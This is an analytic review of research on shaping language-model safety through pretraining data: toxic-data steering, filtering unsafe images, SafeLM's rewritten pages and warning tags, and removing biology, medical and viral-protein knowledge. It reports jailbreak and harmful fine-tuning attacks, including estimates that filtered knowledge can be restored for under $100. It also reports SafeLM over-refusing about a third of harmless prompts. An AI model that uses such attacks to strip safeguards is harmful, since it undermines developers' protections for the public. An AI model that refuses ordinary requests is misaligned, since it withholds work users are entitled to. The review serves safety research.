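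DPO on the same preference pairs barely changed the clean model's score, from 31.15 to 29.67, but cut the 10% model's score from 46.08 to 13.02. This may be the paper's most important result, and it is also the strangest. A distinct toxicity feature might be easy for preference training to turn down, but Li and colleagues did not test that explanation. The experiment used one small model and two seeds, so the result badly needs repeating.

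Toxicity under steering rose again when the 4chan share went above 10%, though it stayed below the clean model's. With DPO, the best share was 10% or 15%, depending on the test. Li and colleagues don't explain why toxicity rose again, and they advise developers to find their own best share by experiment. They included 25% only to make sure the best share fell inside the tested range, and they don't recommend it. These results concern toxicity, which is a propensity, so they aren't a reason to add dangerous knowledge such as weapons instructions.

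### Resistance to attacks

Li and colleagues also suggest that toxic pretraining can make a model more resistant to jailbreaks. They ran an automated attack with 200 harmful prompts. Without steering, the attack success rate was 80% for the clean model and 82% for the 4chan model. With strong steering, the rates fell to 46% and 38.5%, respectively.

That last gap is 7.5 points. Its standard error, if the two sets of results are independent, is

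√( 0.46 × 0.54 / 200 + 0.385 × 0.615 / 200 ) ≈ 0.049

or about 4.9 points, so the gap is roughly 1.5 standard errors. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in eight. The comparison also uses the two strong settings, where the 4chan model's loss was 3.23 and the clean model's was 2.88. A more damaged model may fail to comply simply because it is less able to. The experiment shows that steering helps against this attack, but it is weak evidence that 4chan posts do.

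### Unsafe images in image generators

A larger set of experiments, on text-to-image models, supports filtering. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) trained the same 1.2-billion-parameter model separately on seven image collections. The collections ranged from 100,000 to about 8 million images, of which a safety classifier judged between 0 and 9.6% unsafe. Each trained model then generated 10,000 images, 9,000 of them from prompts meant to produce unsafe content.

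At the largest scale, the share of unsafe output rose with the share of unsafe training images, steeply at first and then hardly at all:

| Unsafe training images | Unsafe output |
|---|---|
| 0% | 16.6% |
| 1.2% | 20.6% |
| 5% | 25.5% |
| 9.6% | 26.4% |

Three other classifiers gave different absolute rates but a similar pattern, and a second training seed reproduced the results to within 0.4 points. A model three times as large behaved almost identically at the two shares the researchers tried, 0% and 1.2%. On harmless prompts, every model produced unsafe images only about 1% of the time. Filtering did not measurably reduce image quality.

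The share of unsafe images mattered more than their number. The same 96,000 unsafe images led to 20.6% unsafe output when they were part of a collection of 8 million and 26.2% when they were part of a collection of 1 million.

However, most of the unsafe output remained after filtering. When Friedrich and colleagues kept only images that all four classifiers considered safe, 13.6% of the model's output was still unsafe, apparently because the model combined harmless elements into unsafe scenes. Replacing the component that reads the prompt with one trained to avoid unsafe concepts lowered the rate to 9.6%, even with the ordinary filter.

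Later training also undid some of the benefit. After fine-tuning on about 3,000 attractive, entirely safe images, the cleanest model's unsafe output rose from 16.6% to 25.3%. That model remained safer than the one trained on 9.6% unsafe images, but the gap narrowed from 9.8 percentage points to 6.9.

These results conflict with Li and colleagues' results less than the two papers' titles suggest. In both experiments, models that had seen more harmful material produced more of it without any intervention. Li and colleagues found that harmful data helped after steering and preference training. Friedrich and colleagues did no preference training, and their fine-tuning was meant to make the pictures prettier. They tried a form of steering, removing a direction for unsafe content from the encoded prompt, but it did not make the model trained without unsafe images any safer.

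The type of harm differs too. Nudity and sexual content depended most strongly on the training data, presumably because a model has to train on nudity to draw it well. Hate, the category closest to what people post on 4chan, showed no significant link to the share of unsafe training images. An image is often hateful because of its context, which a model can create by combining harmless elements.

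### Large models and junk text

Li and colleagues' proposed mechanism depends on crowding, so model size should matter. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) studied how size affects a model's tolerance of poor text in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*. They trained models with 15 million to 7 billion parameters on samples of Common Crawl, the raw web archive that many pretraining corpora are drawn from, and on filtered versions of the same samples.

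With a sample of 670 million tokens, models of 330 million parameters or more did better with the unfiltered text than with any of five filtered versions if they trained for long enough. The smallest model showed no sign of ever doing better with the unfiltered text than with four of the filtered versions.

The researchers then deliberately added junk data, web pages with their words in random order. These pages made the smallest model worse but improved the 330-million-parameter model, even when it trained on twice as much shuffled text as real text. Related words still appear on the same page, so a large enough model can learn something from the shuffled text.

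Mohri and colleagues explain this with a simple linear model that has to learn several unrelated tasks at once. Its lowest possible error is

σ²ᵣ₊₁ + σ²ᵣ₊₂ + … + noise

where r is the model's capacity and the σ's are the strengths of the patterns in the data, from strongest to weakest. A model with too little capacity loses the weakest patterns. Once r is at least the number of patterns, only the noise remains, and junk no longer displaces anything useful.

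This could mean that adding 4chan posts is either more or less useful for larger models. They might absorb toxic text with even less harm to their general ability. But they also have more dimensions, so they might represent toxicity distinctly without any extra 4chan data, which would shrink the benefit of adding it. Mohri and colleagues measured language loss and benchmark scores, not toxicity, so their results don't show which possibility is correct.

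They do expect false text that looks just like true text, such as many pages naming Copenhagen as the capital of France, to hurt models of any size. Such text is similar to a wrongly labelled item in a safety dataset. In a small search of Common Crawl on four exam subjects, pages supporting the correct answer outnumbered pages contradicting it by more than ten to one.

The paper still leaves a use for filters. Mohri and colleagues estimate that training on all 240 trillion tokens of their Common Crawl collection would start to beat training on the data kept by one standard filter at about 10³⁰ computing operations, some 2,000 times the figure they cite for the largest training runs.

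### The lack of a larger replication

Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the 4chan experiment on a larger model. Cost is one likely reason. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes experiments on pretraining data as expensive, error-prone and slow to give feedback.

The closest follow-up, *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens, over 20 times as much text as Li and colleagues used. One model was trained only on text rated safe. Others were also trained on material made from harmful web pages, introduced at the start of pretraining, 20% of the way through, or 60% of the way through. After pretraining, the model trained only on safe text was the most likely to complete harmful requests. Linear probes separated safe from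 harmful text better when the harmful material was introduced earlier, especially if it carried a warning tag.

Both findings fit Li and colleagues' account. But the harmful material included both pages rewritten with explanations of the danger and requests paired with refusals, so the models were learning how to respond to harm as well as what it looks like. Raw forum posts might not have the same effect.

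Another experiment suggests that a fixed amount of harmful text has less effect as the corpus grows. Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, ended the pretraining of a one-billion-parameter Olmo model with 500 million tokens of harmful scenarios, unsafe draft answers and critiques of those drafts. After identical fine-tuning, this model refused harmful requests no more often than one whose pretraining ended with ordinary web text. DPO for helpfulness then lowered the first model's refusal rate by 24 percentage points and the second's by 32. The first model also refused more harmless requests.

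The protection nearly vanished when the model had already been pretrained on far more data. The 500 million tokens preserved about 9 points of refusals when they followed 49 billion tokens of ordinary pretraining, but about half a point when they followed 4 trillion.

If the effect of toxic text also depends on its share of the corpus rather than its amount, Li and colleagues' recipe would be very hard to follow at full scale. Beam's pretraining corpus has 23.8 trillion tokens, and a tenth of that would be more than 2 trillion tokens of toxic posts, about a hundred times the amount of clean text in the Olmo-1B experiment.

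## Rewriting harmful web pages instead of deleting them: SafeLM

Most developers remove harmful web pages from the pretraining corpus. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) rewrote them instead. They trained SafeLM, an open model with 1.7 billion parameters, on text that included harmful pages rewritten as lessons, refusals and moral advice. They also found that a model trained only on the safest pages was less safe than one trained on unfiltered text.

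### Scoring pages from 0 to 5

The pipeline starts with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, scoring web pages for safety and giving a short reason for each score. The pages are a sample from FineWeb, a large public web corpus. Each page gets the highest score that any part of it deserves.

| Score | Typical content |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing unsuitable for children |
| 1 | Mild swearing, passing mentions of alcohol |
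| 2 | Minor insults, casual medical or financial advice, brief mentions of politics or religion |
| 3 | Stereotypes, non-graphic sexual content, moderate violence |
| 4 | Slurs, extremist beliefs, encouragement of self-harm |
| 5 | Hate speech, threats, instructions for illegal acts, people's private information |

Maini and colleagues scored the whole corpus with two models that needed less compute. They took the higher of the two scores for each page because they worried more about missing harmful pages than about flagging harmless ones. One of the models was a small classifier. For this kind of classifier, they mixed 30,000 FineWeb pages with 9,000 toxic examples from 4chan and two toxicity datasets.

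This caution produces many false alarms. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) ran the SafeLM team's released classifier on another corpus and had Claude Opus 4.6 rescore some of the results. Of 975 pages that the classifier had scored 5, Claude confirmed only 2.7% as severe and rated 61% benign. Typical false alarms included source code, chemical safety data sheets and domain ownership records. Taking the higher of two scores makes such mistakes even more likely.

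### Lessons, refusals and moral education

Meta's Llama 3.1-8B rewrote the pages that scored 1 to 3. Its instructions were to keep the facts, explain why the topic was sensitive, and make every sentence safe even out of context. It wrote for an imagined audience of children aged about 11 to 14, in randomly varied formats such as textbook chapters, podcasts, and conversations between parent and child. With early versions of the instructions, the models skipped important details. Asking for a script that a teacher could read aloud worked better. The resulting dataset, SafeWeb, has 100 billion tokens.

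Maini and colleagues turned pages that scored 4 or 5 into refusal dialogues, which form a dataset called RefuseWeb. In each dialogue, one speaker asks for something harmful based on the page, and the other declines, explains why, and sometimes suggests an alternative. The speakers' names and occupations vary.

Llama then turned the dialogues into short educational articles, which make up the Moral Education dataset. Each article is two rewrites away from its original page, so it probably preserves little of that page beyond the type of harm.

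### A warning tag in the text

SafeLM also trains on text that was scored as unsafe, after inserting a special token that means "potentially unsafe content" at random positions. Safe pages don't get this token. The number of tokens inserted is 5% of the text's length, so an unsafe page of 1,000 tokens gets about 50.

Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) tested a forerunner of this idea in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*. They pretrained models of only 124 million parameters on text with a "good" or "bad" token before each sentence, depending on its toxicity score. They then had the models generate text starting from the "good" token, and the average toxicity score of the output fell from 0.0141 to 0.0011. The models could learn from toxic sentences without learning to produce them by default.

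In Korbak's method the model reads the label and then writes text to match. SafeLM's developers use the tag the other way round, as a detector. Suppose the model has written the text y, and q is its estimate of the probability that y is unsafe. Tags take up about 5% of positions in unsafe text and none in safe text, so a well-trained model should predict a tag next with probability

P(tag | y) ≈ 0.05 × q

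This probability rises when the text starts to look harmful, so a method called Safe Beam Search uses it to filter candidate answers. Ordinary beam search extends several partial answers at once with likely next tokens and keeps the most probable results. Safe Beam Search first discards the half of the candidates with the highest P(tag | y), then keeps the most probable of the rest.

The method always discards half of the candidates, even if all of them are harmless, because it has no fixed threshold. If all of them are harmful, it still keeps half, so it can only steer towards a safer answer that is already among the candidates.

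The best time to introduce the tags depends on how the model will generate text. Sam and colleagues, most of whom also worked on SafeLM, found that Safe Beam Search gave the safest results after maths fine-tuning when tagged text was present from the start of pretraining. With ordinary generation, adding it 20% or 60% of the way through was often better. A developer therefore has to choose the generation method before training starts.

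### Attack success after harmless fine-tuning

All the SafeLM models had nearly the same post-training, on general conversations plus WildGuardMix and WildJailbreak. Afterwards they all looked about equally safe, with attack success rates that Maini and colleagues describe as near zero. (They also write that the standard model's rate later nearly quadrupled, which would put it at about 10% at this stage.)

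The differences appeared when the researchers fine-tuned each model on GSM8K, a set of harmless school mathematics problems, and repeated the safety tests. Fine-tuning on harmless data often weakens refusals, and anyone who downloads an open model may fine-tune it this way without thinking about safety.

| Pretraining data | Attack success rate after maths fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| Raw web pages | 38.8% |
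| Safest pages only (score 0) | 43.8% |
| Safest pages and rewritten pages | 33.6% |
| The same, with refusal dialogues | 25.1% |
| The same, with moral education | 20.0% |
| The same, with warning tags and Safe Beam Search | about 8% |

In Maini and colleagues' figures, the rewritten pages lowered the rate the most, by 10.2 percentage points, compared with 8.5 for the refusals and 5.1 for moral education. They nevertheless write that moral education brought the largest gain. The order of the datasets also affects these figures, because the rate was already lower when each later one was added.

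The last row combines a change in the training data with a change in how the model generates text, so the table doesn't show how much the tags alone contributed. But the timing of the tags clearly mattered. When the researchers added them only during fine-tuning, the rate after the maths problems was about 30%.

The rewriting did little damage to general ability. The average score on nine standard benchmarks was 42.8% with raw pages and 42.9% with all three new datasets. The effect on over-refusal is less clear. Maini and colleagues found no increase on 300 harmless requests about sensitive topics, but Minder and colleagues found that SafeLM refused 33.2% of harmless prompts, about twice as many as their own models. When they applied their own post-training to SafeLM's pretrained model, over-refusal fell to 17.3% and attack success rose. This suggests that much of SafeLM's over-refusal comes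 from its original post-training.

Minder and colleagues also found that a small amount of safety data can protect refusals during later fine-tuning. They fine-tuned several models on 60,000 chemistry examples, and the attack success rate on one set of direct harmful requests rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%. None of their pretraining methods clearly prevented this. But when they mixed in 3,000 safety examples from the original post-training, the rate stayed at about 2%. A developer who controls the fine-tuning can easily do the same, so refusals that survive fine-tuning matter most when someone else does it and leaves out the safety examples.

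### Why did the safest pages do worse?

Maini and colleagues argue that a model that has never seen unsafe patterns can't learn how to respond to them. As stated, this doesn't fit their experiment very well. The model trained on the safest pages did see unsafe patterns, because its post-training included many thousands of harmful requests with refusals. If its attack success rate was near zero before the maths problems, it had learned to respond to unsafe patterns, but its refusals didn't last.

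A weaker version of the argument is more plausible. Refusals may last longer when they rely on a clear concept of harm learned in pretraining than when they rely on superficial features of the training prompts. This is close to the reasoning behind the 4chan experiment, but Maini and colleagues didn't test it directly.

Loss of variety is another possible explanation. Score 0 is a strict standard, and besides hate speech, the filter removed casual medical advice, passing references to politics and many pages flagged by mistake. Korbak and colleagues had already warned that less varied training data can make a model less robust.

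The evidence for this explanation is mixed. The model trained on the safest pages averaged 42.7% on the general benchmarks, almost the same as the raw-data model, so it wasn't noticeably less capable. But those benchmarks test school science and trivia. They don't measure whether the model saw enough arguments, insults and bad advice in training to cope with unusual requests. In Korbak's own experiments, filtered models were among the most resistant to prompts designed to draw out bad behaviour, though those models were tiny and had no post-training. A good test would be to delete an equal number of harmless pages at random and see whether attack success rises by as much.

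The gap might also be partly chance. It is only five points, and small differences in training can change how much a model forgets. The follow-up by Sam and colleagues doesn't settle this, because it didn't include a model trained on raw pages.

The evidence that the added datasets helped is much stronger than the evidence that filtering did harm, since the rate fell at every step, from 43.8% to 20.0%. The comparison doesn't show whether removing the original pages helped at all, because it doesn't include a model trained on the raw pages plus the refusals and moral education.

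### A re-test with harmful fine-tuning

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) had kept dangerous biology out of their own models by filtering, and they wanted to know why filtering had failed here. They attacked two of the SafeLM team's models, the standard one and a filtered one, in several ways. In the fine-tuning attacks, they trained the models on 3,900 harmful requests with compliant answers, then tested them on 250 others.

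The filtered model and its variants were only slightly more resistant on average, and not consistently. They were substantially more vulnerable to few-shot attacks, which use examples in the prompt.

The unfiltered model did slightly better after harmless fine-tuning, and the filtered one did slightly better after harmful fine-tuning. This kind of filtering therefore probably makes little difference to how long refusals last. O'Brien and colleagues didn't attack the models trained on rewritten pages, so the re-test doesn't show whether rewriting makes refusals last longer. They also caution that results from such small models may not hold for large ones.

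They suggest that Maini's explanation applies to propensities but not to knowledge. Almost any model can attempt to comply with a harmful request, whatever pages a developer removes. Precise scientific facts come from a few documents, so removing them can leave a lasting gap in a model's knowledge.

If this is right, rewriting could be a bad way to handle dangerous knowledge, as a toy experiment suggests. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Safe Data*, invented a small world of drugs and their effects, where asking what a drug does was allowed but asking which drug would cause a given injury counted as harmful. They either deleted the statements that answered harmful questions or rewrote them with a warning.

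| Treatment of harmful statements | Attack success, jailbreak | Attack success, harmless fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted | 30.6% | 43.2% |
| Rewritten with a warning | 43.0% | 62.0% |

Rewriting did worse, presumably because the rewritten statement still named the drug. Deletion didn't work well either, since the model could work backwards from permitted statements about side effects. When the researchers deleted every mention of a harmful effect, attacks almost never succeeded, but accuracy on safe questions fell from 73.5% to 53.9%.

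### The data safety report card

Maini and colleagues propose that every pretraining dataset come with a data safety report card. The card contains a chart of the safety scores in a sample of the data and a count, per million tokens, of phrases associated with 14 categories of harm, such as violent and non-violent crime.

This would be more informative than the sentence or two on filtering in many technical reports. If developers all used the same classifier and phrase list, outsiders could compare datasets.

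But the card measures sensitive topics at least as much as harm. The phrase list includes "credit card fraud" and "identity theft", which also appear in banks' advice to customers. Maini and colleagues accept that the counts shouldn't fall to zero in rewritten text, because explaining a danger means naming it. The scores have a similar problem. The classifier rated 1.0% of documents severe in the corpus that Minder and colleagues used, but their audit suggests most of those ratings were wrong.

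The card also leaves out the purpose of each text. A refusal dialogue can contain the same phrases as a threat and add to the same count. The card doesn't show how much of the dataset a model rewrote or whether the rewritten text is true.

### Is a rewritten page more accurate?

One example in *Safety Pretraining* is an archive page about a postcard of a lynching. The page gives the place and year (Duluth, Minnesota, 1920), mentions three victims, and notes that such postcards were popular souvenirs. In the rewritten version, a child asks a parent about the picture, and the parent explains that lynchings were a painful part of the country's history, often connected to racism.

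The paper prints only the opening of that conversation, and this excerpt leaves out the place, the year, the number of victims and the souvenirs. The child also describes people hanging from trees, but the archive page mentions no trees, and the mob in Duluth used a lamp post.

The original page is accurate, though its subject is horrifying. The rewritten version adds moral context but is a worse record of what happened. The balance could be different for a page that praises a lynching or recommends a fake cure, because a good rewrite would replace the false or hateful claim with a true explanation. That would make the page more accurate, though less faithful to what its author wrote.

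A developer who wants a model to learn facts and good manners may not care that no parent and child ever had this conversation, but the rewritten page is useless for studying how people write about race online. Either way, the facts need checking. Maini and colleagues looked for omissions while they refined the instructions, but they give no error rate for the finished 100 billion tokens.

The benchmark results weakly suggest some loss of detail. On TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, the model trained on raw data scored 35.2%, and the model trained on the safest pages plus rewritten ones scored 33.0%, even though its average over all nine benchmarks was slightly higher. The difference is small and may be noise, but blurring names and dates would lower the TriviaQA score.

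Adding a comment to a page avoids the problem. Minder and colleagues left the original text in place and inserted short reflections, averaging 53 tokens, into about 10% of their documents. A model wrote each reflection by comparing the text so far with a written list of values. The reflections increased the size of the corpus by only 0.55%, and models trained with them resisted jailbreaks better than models trained on the same corpus without reflections, with or without the harmful pages. On the Duluth page, a comment could explain what was wrong while keeping the date and place.

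## Removing dangerous knowledge: biology, medicine and refusal

When facts themselves are dangerous, developers have to delete them from the training data, and filtering has worked best on this kind of material. A comment beside the Duluth postcard can teach a model what was wrong with lynching, but adding one to instructions for a biological weapon would do much less good, because the instructions would still be in the corpus. However, developers also want the finished model to refuse questions about the deleted subject, and it isn't obvious that a model can recognise a subject it never learned.

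### Filtering biology out of the corpus

For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without text about biology that could help someone make a weapon. They tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test on subjects such as dual-use virology. Its questions are fairly harmless and stand in for knowledge too dangerous to publish in a test.

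Their filter has two stages. The first checks documents against a list of keywords that a Meta model compiled from 24,453 scientific documents on risky biology. More than 90% of the corpus contains too few of these keywords to be flagged and is kept without further checks. In the second stage, a small classifier selects which of the remaining documents to delete. Running the classifier took 0.83% as much computing as training the model.

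The strongest version of the filter skipped the classifier and deleted every document the keyword list flagged. It removed 8.4% of documents in the main part of pretraining and 9.4% in the final part, which contains more scientific and instructional text. A weaker version used the classifier in the final part and deleted only 5.0% of documents there. A keyword list with words like "pathogen" must flag a lot of harmless biology, but the filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension.

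Multiple-choice tests can overstate what a model knows. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP-Bio, compared with 25% for random guessing. O'Brien and colleagues therefore removed the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. They also used a harder version of the test, in which the model never sees the options together and the researchers measure the probability it assigns to each answer separately. The filtered models did no better than chance on this version.

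### Retraining the model on what it missed

Anyone who downloads an open model can fine-tune it on the missing subject. Safeguards that developers add after pretraining usually fail within a few hundred steps of such fine-tuning. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their filtered models for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of risky biology, and the models resisted this training more than ten times as long as those with the best later safeguards. Fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia text quickly undid the later safeguards but didn't restore the missing knowledge.

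This protection is cheap to undo. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that one such attack costs about $50 in computing and conclude that someone could reverse the filter for less than $100. Their estimate assumes the attacker already has suitable text.

O'Brien and colleagues hope that the text will be the expensive part of an attack. The WMDP tests and their accompanying documents cost more than $200,000 to make. But the attack used the same 24,453 documents that supplied the filter's keywords. A developer has to collect examples of dangerous text before finding more of it in a corpus, and an attacker needs the same collection. O'Brien and colleagues chose not to publish the documents their filter removed.

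### Facts supplied in the prompt

A model that doesn't know a fact can still use it when someone provides it. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models answered well when the abstract was in the prompt. A chatbot with a search tool could find such text by itself, but so could a person with the same tool, which limits how much the chatbot adds.

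Circuit breaking, a kind of fine-tuning that scrambles a model's activations when it processes dangerous text, made the models worse at using the abstracts. It also made filtered models more resistant to some other attacks, so the two methods work well together. But no combination of defenses stopped an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract.

The researchers also tried adding false biology to the corpus. They used Claude to write two false versions of the risky documents, one with errors that a layperson wouldn't notice and one that was a muddle of high-school cell biology. Neither version improved on filtering alone. Fine-tuning on the false documents often raised the filtered models' scores on the dangerous questions. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the documents familiarised the models with biology in general, which helped them guess.

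### Anthropic's filter

In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) describe a similar experiment at Anthropic, covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They pretrained models in pairs, one on unfiltered text and the other on the same number of documents that a classifier had judged harmless.

At the setting they preferred, accuracy on the dangerous questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Chen and colleagues report this as a 33% reduction, because they count only the part of the score above the 25% that guessing would produce:

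1 − (30.8 − 25) / (33.7 − 25) = 1 − 5.8 / 8.7 ≈ 0.33

The drop is much larger than the reported margin of 0.4 points on each score, and tests of prose, code, mathematics and general knowledge showed no significant loss. But the unfiltered model had so little knowledge of these weapons that the experiment can't show how well the filter would work on a more capable model. Chen and colleagues didn't try to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning.

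The researchers had no labelled documents to test their classifiers on, so they had language models write some. A helpful-only version of Claude wrote the harmful ones by answering weapons questions. A large Claude model with written instructions classified these synthetic documents best, but it was too expensive to run on the whole corpus. The researchers instead used a small fine-tuned classifier on the corpus and tried the large model as a second check. With the second check, filtering slightly increased the trained model's score on the dangerous questions.

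Chen and colleagues suggest that real web pages differ too much from the synthetic ones. In data quality terms, the test set was accurate but not representative, which led them to overrate a classifier. They used the small classifier alone for the final filter.

### Knowledge and propensities

O'Brien and colleagues hypothesized from their biology results that filtering can remove knowledge, which depends on few documents, but not propensities. A model can assemble an insult from ordinary words, so it can still produce insults after a developer deletes them from the corpus.

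The toxicity results fit this hypothesis but test it only weakly, because O'Brien and colleagues devised it partly to explain them. The image generators are a fairer test. Filtering reduced nudity, which a model can't draw without examples, much more than it reduced hate.

Other cases fit less well. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, which shares several authors with *Deep Ignorance*, cites one study in which filtering didn't work on gpt-oss, an open model from OpenAI, and another in which it didn't durably remove niche scientific topics. The second failure is surprising, because knowledge of a niche topic should rest on few documents. The paper suggests that results may depend on how developers build the filter, and notes that developers rarely publish enough detail to check this.

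In the toy world of drugs and side effects, deleting statements failed even though they were precise facts, because the model could work them out from other statements. Whether a model can reconstruct a fact from the rest of the corpus may therefore matter more than how many documents state it. This would explain why propensities are hard to filter out, since a model can reconstruct them from almost anything. It would also make hacking a difficult case. *Open Technical Problems* leaves open whether filtering can limit hacking skills, which overlap heavily with the skills of people who defend computers.

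### Removing words instead of documents

Deleting a whole document can remove useful text along with the dangerous part. If an article about water-saving greenhouses mentions *E. coli* once, a document filter has to either keep the mention or discard the whole article. Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered individual tokens instead in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. Their models, with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, were too small to have dangerous abilities worth measuring, so the researchers removed medical knowledge and tried to preserve biology and everything else.

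They tested two methods. In loss masking, the model reads the medical tokens but doesn't learn to predict them. The pretraining loss becomes

L = −Σₜ mₜ log π(yₜ | y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

where mₜ is 0 for a medical token and 1 for any other. In token removal, the researchers also replace each medical token with a placeholder, so the model never reads it at all. Removal leaves gaps in the text, but it stops the model from picking up what medical words mean from the sentences around them.

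Whether "virus" is a medical word depends on context, so a keyword list can't reliably identify medical text. To produce labelled examples, Rathi and Radford used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations down into features that people can often interpret. They selected 600 medical features and labelled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of them, then extended the label to neighbouring tokens that activated at least one. They trained a much smaller classifier on these labels and used it to process the corpus. About 11% of the classifier's decisions differed from the autoencoder-based labels, which also contained errors.

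The filter worked anyway. To measure its effect, Rathi and Radford asked how much computing an *unfiltered* model would need to predict medical text equally well:

slowdown = C / C′

Here C is the computing used to train the filtered model and C′ is the smaller amount that brings an unfiltered model to the same loss on medical text. For the largest models, the slowdown was about 30-fold with document filtering and more than 7,000-fold with token removal. Both figures grew with model size. One token-filtered model wrote that "bone cysts are a type of bacteria". The filtered models scored close to chance on two medical exams, but their scores in science and the humanities held up.

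When the researchers flipped some labels at random, even a small increase in errors made the filter much less effective. Developers can compensate by setting a stricter threshold, which deletes more harmless text along with the medical text. Large models handle this better than small ones because they learn more from the remaining text, but stricter filters still reduced general ability somewhat in these experiments.

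### Can a model refuse what it never learned?

The toxicity experiments suggest that a model trained without medical text might struggle to refuse medical questions. Models trained on smaller amounts of toxic text were worse at recognising it, and a model has to recognise a medical question in order to refuse it.

Rathi and Radford tested this by fine-tuning their 1.8-billion-parameter chat models to decline health questions and answer ordinary requests. They used health questions that people commonly search for, and took the ordinary requests from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, after removing any medical ones. They repeated the training with three random seeds and tested the models on new questions of both kinds.

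| Pretraining data | Refusals of new health questions | Refusals of new ordinary requests |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | Baseline | Baseline |
| Medical tokens removed | About twice the baseline | No notable increase |
| Medical tokens masked in the loss | Slightly below the baseline | No notable increase |
| Medical documents removed | Only slightly more often than ordinary requests | Almost as often as health questions |

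The model trained on no medical tokens was the best at refusing medical questions, while the model whose developers had removed whole documents barely distinguished the questions it should refuse from the rest.

Rathi and Radford argue that token removal made refusing medical questions easier to learn. The model can learn to refuse whenever a question contains words it was hardly ever trained on, which requires no understanding of medicine. This shortcut doesn't work for toxicity, because threats consist of words the model was trained on thousands of times in other settings. If this is right, the refusal test doesn't contradict the toxicity experiments.

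The explanation could also account for the poor result with document filtering, though the paper doesn't test this. Many documents that aren't about medicine contain medical words, and a document filter keeps those documents. The model therefore gets some training on medical words, too little to learn medicine but perhaps enough to blur the boundary between familiar and unfamiliar.

In a simpler test of recognition, linear probes could tell medical from non-medical tokens almost as well in the filtered models as in the unfiltered one, and the gap shrank as the models grew. The document-filtered model apparently had the information it needed to refuse selectively, but did not learn to use that information in refusal training.

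Rathi and Radford's test for over-refusal is incomplete because none of the ordinary requests were designed to look medical. Asking about a computer virus, or about a novel set in a hospital, would show whether the model refuses medicine or just unfamiliar words. The experiments with WildJailbreak suggest that refusal training goes wrong on such lookalikes. Rathi and Radford also didn't try jailbreaks.

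Rathi and Radford did find one clear drawback to filtering. They trained probes to tell text about neurology from text about infectious disease, both of which the filter had removed, and the filtered models did worse than the unfiltered one. A model that has learned neither field represents the two similarly, so a developer could train it to refuse all medical questions but would have trouble making it refuse only the dangerous ones. A filter for weapons knowledge should therefore remove as little as possible beyond the dangerous material. If it removes vaccine research along with weapons research, the model will probably treat questions about the two the same way.

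Companies that keep their models on their own servers can avoid this problem. Rathi and Radford suggest offering the public a filtered model and giving trusted users one with the full knowledge. The company wouldn't have to pretrain twice, because it could add the missing subject to the filtered model afterwards at reasonable cost. A filtered model can still use dangerous facts supplied in its prompt, and O'Brien and colleagues point out that this weakness could be useful here, since a company could connect the model to a restricted database when a trusted biologist is using it. Neither arrangement works for a model that anyone can download.

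### Viral proteins

Biologists also use language models trained on proteins instead of text. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and the model learns to fill in missing ones, which makes it useful for predicting how a mutation will change a protein. Developers usually release these models openly, and some remove viral proteins from the training data to make the models less useful for designing pathogens.

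Maiwald and colleagues tested this safeguard on models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters. Filtering out viral proteins made the models worse with viral proteins and left their performance on other proteins almost unchanged. The damage grew with size. Going from the smallest model to the largest improved the prediction of viral mutations by 0.196 without filtering but only 0.071 with it. (The measure is a rank correlation, where 1 means that the model puts the mutations in exactly the right order.)

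Most of the damage, however, was to predictions for retroviruses, the family that includes HIV. In the largest model, the correlation fell by 0.342 for retroviruses and by only 0.018 for the family that includes influenza. In a separate test of filling in missing amino acids, performance tended to fall most for the families that the unfiltered models predicted best. A filter can't remove much ability where the unfiltered model has little. This is reassuring about the unfiltered model, but it also means that an average over all viruses is a poor guide to whether the filter protects against any particular one.

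Fine-tuning on the removed proteins restored the lost performance. The computing cost between $47 and $79 for the largest model and much less for the smaller ones. The proteins were free from a public database, so attackers would not face the data costs that O'Brien and colleagues hope will slow them down.

### Training against the removed documents

The dangerous documents that a developer filters out of a corpus can still be used in training. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) removed medical documents from a pretraining corpus, then used the most medical of them to train the model away from medicine while it learned from the rest of the corpus.

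Ordinary training changes the model's parameters θ to lower the loss on the next piece of text. After every 50 such steps, Glarou and Jaggi took one step that raised the loss on a batch of removed documents. In outline:

- ordinary step: θ ← θ − η ∇ℓ(kept text)
- suppression step: θ ← θ + cη ∇ℓ(removed text)

Here ℓ is the prediction loss, ∇ℓ is the direction in which it rises fastest, η is the size of an ordinary step, and c makes the suppression steps three to five times larger. The ordinary steps between suppression steps repair most of the damage to the model's knowledge of other subjects.

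They measured how much medical text an attacker would need to make each model as good at predicting medical papers as an unfiltered one. For models with about one billion parameters, the results were:

| Safeguard | Medical text needed (million tokens) | Compared with document filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.10 | 1× |
| Document filtering, then unlearning after pretraining | 0.15 | 1.5× |
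| Token filtering | 0.23 | 2.2× |
| Document filtering with suppression | 2.09 | 20.4× |

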